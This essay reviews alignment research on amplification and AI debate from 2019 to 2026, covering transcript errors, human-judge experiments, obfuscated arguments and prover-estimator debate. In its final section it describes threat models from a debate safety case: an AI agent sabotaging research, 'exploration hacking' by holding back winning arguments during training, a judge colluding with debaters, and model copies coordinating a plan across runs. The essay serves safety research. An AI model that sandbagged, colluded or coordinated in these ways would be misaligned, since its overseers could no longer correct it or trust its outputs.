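Some thinking may not split into smaller parts at all. Alex Zhu raised this possibility in 2019, citing Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for solving problems in flashes of insight he could not explain. It isn't clear how a tree of explicit verbal steps would reproduce those insights.

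Recursive reward modeling, a related method that Shah also described, partly avoids this problem by splitting up the evaluation instead of the task. Suppose an AI system writes fantasy novels. Reading each one in full would take too long, so other systems summarize the plot, comment on the prose and describe how the characters develop, and a person evaluates the book with their help. The writing itself can depend on inspiration, as long as the evaluation can be split up. Perry later devoted the Future of Life Institute episode *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) to the method.

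Commenting on the 2020 episode, a reader argued that a large tree of imitations of a person, splitting up a moral question and trying very hard to answer it, could reason about morality better than any human. Shah asked where the extra information would come from. The reader replied that there is no hidden list of true human values to discover, and that better moral reasoning just means reflecting more carefully by standards people already hold. Shah said he completely agreed. On this view, a tree can help with questions that need more thought, even if it has no more information than a single person.

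### Cost and general intelligence

One of Shah's two practical worries about amplification and debate was that researchers might never build generally intelligent agents, in which case neither method would really work. Christiano's argument about corrigibility requires an agent that can work out what its user wants, and Shah said the systems of 2019 could not do this unless people specially engineered them to. That worry is much weaker now, since language models answer questions on almost any subject and can easily infer that a user would not want to be lied to. It is still uncertain whether a given model will act on that inference.

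Shah's other worry was that if other systems were much cheaper to run, economic pressure would lead people to use those instead. He said that Christiano knew about both problems, had listed computational efficiency as a requirement, and was still optimistic, so Shah did not put much weight on his own doubts. Shah didn't say why Christiano was optimistic.

Most of the extra resources amplification needs go into training, and in the toy experiments the increase was modest enough that a developer might accept it. A bigger danger is that dividing up the work could make the answers worse.

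Shah had an argument for expecting this, although he made it about Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, a proposal in which many narrow systems cooperate on large tasks. Engineers used to build speech and image recognition systems from separate, hand-designed modules, but single neural networks trained on the whole task at once easily beat those systems. A module can use only the information that reaches it, and designers can't fully optimize what the modules pass to each other. According to Shah, Drexler answered that high-level tasks lose little from being divided and that modular systems save computation. Shah replied that people divide work because their brains are small, a limit that AI systems won't share.

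The same argument applies to deliberation trees, since each node sees only its own small question. But training a network on a whole task requires someone to score its results, which is easy for speech recognition. Nobody can reliably score the design of a transit system, and amplification was meant for tasks of that kind.

Shah and Shlegeris disagreed in 2020 about whether companies would pay for alignment. Shah expected them to have good reasons to, because they would sell assistants that schedule meetings and book flights before anyone built a superintelligent system, and customers would want these assistants to do as they ask. Shlegeris feared that companies would solve the obvious alignment problems and leave the subtle ones. As an example, he said that he gave almost every Uber driver five stars, although some were clearly more pleasant than others, and that Uber did not seem to try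 very hard to fix this. He acknowledged that Uber might say most passengers care more about price, and that it might well be right. Shah said he had been about to make the same point.

Shlegeris's worry is the more serious one for amplification. Customers notice when an assistant books the wrong flight and will pay to avoid it, but amplification is supposed to prevent errors that customers can't see.

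Shah was somewhat hopeful about a different route to corrigible systems. He thought continued research on how current AI systems can learn what people want in particular tasks might produce corrigible systems that were not generally intelligent. He called this speculative and much less concrete than the case for amplification.

### Errors in the transcripts

The transcript of Part 1 reverses Shah's opinion at an important point. It quotes him as saying that amplification and debate, if people implemented them, would probably lead to "incorrigible behavior", meaning that the agents wouldn't try to help their users. He must have meant "corrigible". He had just said that corrigibility was what excited him most, and he then introduced his two practical concerns with "But I am worried", which makes sense only after something favorable.

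A few lines later, a misplaced full stop makes the transcript read as if Christiano were unworried "due to economic pressures". Those words belong to the previous sentence, where they explain why people would choose cheaper systems. Shortly afterwards, the transcript has "portability" where Shah evidently said "corrigibility", and in several places it has "factory cognition" instead of "factored cognition".

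Part 2 has similar slips. Its transcript has "no free lens" for the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about the limits of learning without assumptions, and "givens" for "gibbons" in an example about image classifiers mistaking pandas for gibbons. Irving's transcript has "NDP" for MDP (Markov decision process), the standard mathematical model of an agent choosing a sequence of actions. These slips are harmless to a specialist, but the podcast was also for people new to the field.

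The institute took more care with the 2020 transcript. The conversation followed Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* (2020), and the institute edited the text for style and clarity before posting it on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers write. Perry also recorded short additions after the interview to clarify some of Shah's remarks. One reader emailed corrections and reported that most were now in the text. Shah also confirmed a reader's guess about which paper on image classifiers he had been referring to.

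Shah also used the comments to correct himself. In the interview he had said that under one definition of power, an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses power. He now wrote that he had confused two definitions, since such an agent can still lose power by doing something irreversible. He also clarified his claim that the world handles the dangers of biotechnology reasonably well. He did not think biosecurity was as good as it should be, and meant only that no accident had yet been catastrophic. He added that he would change his mind significantly if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a laboratory.

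Neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum appears to have a post of the 2019 transcripts, Irving's or Shah's, or a comment thread where readers could have caught the errors. Shah included his two episodes in the Alignment Newsletter of 28 April 2019, which led with Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). He wrote that Part 1 covers who works on what and Part 2 goes into the details, and he strongly recommended both to people trying to find their way around the field. The entry lists amplification, debate and factored cognition among the topics but does not summarize the arguments or mention the slip about corrigibility. The Future of Life Institute's separate podcast site has the recording of Part 1, with notes and a reading list.

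## 2019 to 2026: testing the objections to debate

In the Future of Life Institute interview of March 2019, Irving also explained how debate could fail. Judges might be too biased, and debaters might be too weak to find the fact that settles a question. Some true answers might have no short argument to support them. An agent could also become very good at winning debates while developing goals of its own. Most of what researchers have learned since then comes from experiments with human judges and from theorems.

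### People as judges

Irving's greatest worry was that "humans are flawed in a variety of ways". Two weeks earlier, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, he and Amanda Askell had described debate as an amplifier that can make judgment better or worse. Debate helps a judge who drops a bias when someone points it out, but it harms one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because training then rewards the debater who confirms it. They guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they did not know on which side people fall. Voting has a similar threshold. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35%.

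In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. The experimenters have to know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters also have to be skilled, because even if honest amateurs beat dishonest ones, a practised liar might still beat the honest amateurs. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals in Philip Tetlock's research. Nobody on Irving's project had run experiments of this kind, so OpenAI advertised for full-time social scientists when it announced the paper.

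The results since then are mixed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments with human and language-model debaters. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Experiments with a smaller information gap, or none, have not shown the same benefit. This is a serious limitation because debate is meant for systems that reason better than their judges, not just systems that have read something their judges haven't. Most of the experiments also used short debates and the same set of reading-comprehension questions, so they hardly tested whether debaters can follow a disagreement through many levels.

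Perry had objected that debaters could exploit a judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 judges, who came from an online panel, each read one debate without having seen the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four tactics:

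- anchoring, which means building the whole case around the facts that side opened with
- padding the case with extra words and detail
- relying on a logical fallacy
- using legal or forensic jargon

Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the tactic and sometimes its opponent did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a tactic, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference gives the estimated effect: a tactic moves verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for all four tactics favoured the side using them, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate could afterwards identify the more biased side. Familiarity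 with the tactic did not help people resist it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time in the unaltered debates, and using a tactic did not visibly raise the first speaker's share. The whole shift came from debates in which the second speaker used one. This difference between the speakers may be chance, since only 72 people judged the unaltered debates. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using the tactic and swayed none the other way. This selected tactics that had already worked on a model, but training would make a similar selection because it reinforces whatever wins.

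More importantly, the opponent never responded to the tactic. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns and left the other's unchanged. In a real debate, the opponent could point out that the jargon adds nothing, a remedy raised in the interview but not tested in the study.

Even without manipulation, the judges identified the culprit in only about 51% of debates, no better than chance. The task was hard by design, since the innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had most often wrongly accused, and each side had only one rebuttal. But if judges can't tell who is right, training won't systematically favor the honest debater, which is a bigger problem than a shift of 8.6 points.

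Irving also worried in 2019 that the judge, a model trained to predict people's verdicts, might need to reach human level before it could train any debaters. Developers would then have to align the judge first. He hoped that judging would be easier than debating. Buhl and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, a judge so capable that it deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

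### Flaws that nobody can find

Irving's black swan example showed that an honest debater can lose because the decisive fact is too hard to find. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a worse problem in *Debate update*, which they had encountered in debates between people. They had found ways to stop some other tricks. For example, a liar could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning only after hearing the objection. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the liar that has not heard the objection.

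They could not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may know the argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. In BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post, they say the problem may limit amplification as well as debate.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Neither she nor Bob can find a factor, but she doesn't need one to make this argument. Bob knows that she is wrong, and he has to name the interval where the factor is. Alice then divides that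 interval into ten, and so on. If Bob has to guess each time, he will be right six times in a row in only one debate in a million.

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem had allowed the honest side exponentially many steps. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. Alice's trick with the prime number no longer works, because she could never write down all the candidate factors.

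Honest debaters face the same requirement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for another AI system to check may be far too long to write out for a person. The debaters can then explore only part of it, which makes obfuscation possible again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the error, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

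1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

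In each round except the last, the rules compare Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities imply about it. In the last round, they compare it with the human verdict. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too high. Before weighting, she gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If 90% is correct, her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Later rounds count for more, so if Bob gives dishonest probabilities early on, he loses more at the end than he gained.

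In the prime-number example, Bob can now say that each of Alice's ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, but that exactly one is false. Her main claim is true only if all ten are, so its probability is zero. She can't gain anything by attacking any of Bob's numbers, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Likewise, if Bob has good reason to think that a black swan exists somewhere, he can say so without finding it.

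The guarantee assumes, among other things, that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fixed. Suppose a drug appears to work in two thirds of its studies. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 100-step proof can be certain to contain an error even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so its ρ is 100.

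A high ρ makes training very slow, since the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, the drug needs about 1,000 debates and the proof about ten billion. When an argument is unstable, the rules favor Bob even if Alice is right, so the method remains safe but gives no useful answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to computer-checked proofs and using debate for the rest.

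Bob's workload is another difficulty. The proof shows that he needs only somewhat more computation than Alice, but its bound includes the factor *q* × 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Stable conclusions tend to rest on many pieces of evidence, so arguments that meet the stability condition also tend to increase Bob's workload. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

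The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. The result holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may still get any particular question wrong.

### The average height of a person

Some questions are awkward for debate even when both debaters know the answer. Irving's example was the average height of everyone in the world. In an ordinary debate, the debaters would keep halving the population, as in the debate about counting primes, and would need 33 rounds to get from eight billion people to one. Irving said it would be "super embarrassing" if an elaborate safety method could not quickly answer such a simple question.

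A random choice reduces the debate to two steps. Alice claims that the average is *c*. Someone then picks a person at random, measures that person's height *h*, and gives Alice a penalty of (*c* − *h*)². If the true average is μ, her expected penalty is:

average of (*c* − *h*)² = (*c* − μ)² + average of (*h* − μ)²

No other term appears because the differences above and below the average cancel out. Alice can't change the last term, which measures how much heights vary, so her best claim is *c* = μ. For three people with heights of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres, her average penalty would be 0.0067 if she claimed 1.6 and 0.0167 if she claimed 1.7.

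However, a single measurement is weak evidence. If the standard deviation of heights is ten centimetres, this variation adds 0.01 to the average penalty, while an error of one centimetre adds only 0.0001. Training can average over many debates, but a user who sees only one can't tell an honest claim from a slightly wrong one. The method also fails if a debater can influence who gets measured.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate brought chance into the theory more generally by allowing the human judge to answer the same question differently on different occasions, with fixed probabilities. The honest side then wins more often than not, rather than always, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. For example, if the honest side has a two-in-three chance of winning each debate, it wins a best-of-three series 74% of the time.

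Irving thought weather forecasts were harder. A forecaster who has studied years of data may feel that it will rain tomorrow without being able to say why. The judge could still apply the squared penalty to the forecaster's stated probability a day later, but in a debate the judge has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't help, because it requires reasoning that the debaters can write out and a person can check. Buhl and colleagues expect the same difficulty in AI research, where good judgement about which experiments to run may be hard to defend step by step. Irving had some ideas in 2019 but called the problem unresolved, and in 2025 he and his co-authors still listed it as an open question.

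### Winning debates and being aligned

Irving wanted interpretability tools because even a perfect judge can reward only what the agents say. Without them, Bob could accuse Alice of malice in every debate, and nobody could check the accusation. He also expected a very capable agent's thoughts to be so complicated that people would need something like debate or amplification to understand them.

By 2025 Irving was at the UK AI Security Institute, where he and Buhl and colleagues tried an approach that does not require reading an agent's motives. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument rests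 on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate close to its best | Further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the agent isn't avoiding strong moves |
| An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong | A proof that the rules defeat obfuscated arguments, and tests of human judges | Evidence that real questions are stable and that judges make few systematic errors |
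| The agent stays this accurate in use | Debate training continues during use | A substitute for situations where even a few errors are dangerous |
| A small number of errors can't cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and repeated debates about the final paper | An argument for settings that are less contained |

The first two claims need the most work. An agent might avoid certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and expect to need methods that look inside the model. Debate would therefore still need the interpretability tools Irving wished for in 2019, but for the narrower task of detecting whether an agent is holding back.

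The last claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are errors, and sabotage takes ten errors in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes no errors in nine runs and ten in the next has the same average error rate, and its sabotage succeeds. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that separate runs can't coordinate. They acknowledge that resetting the data centre may not be enough, because every run uses the same model, and copies of it might settle on the same plan without communicating.
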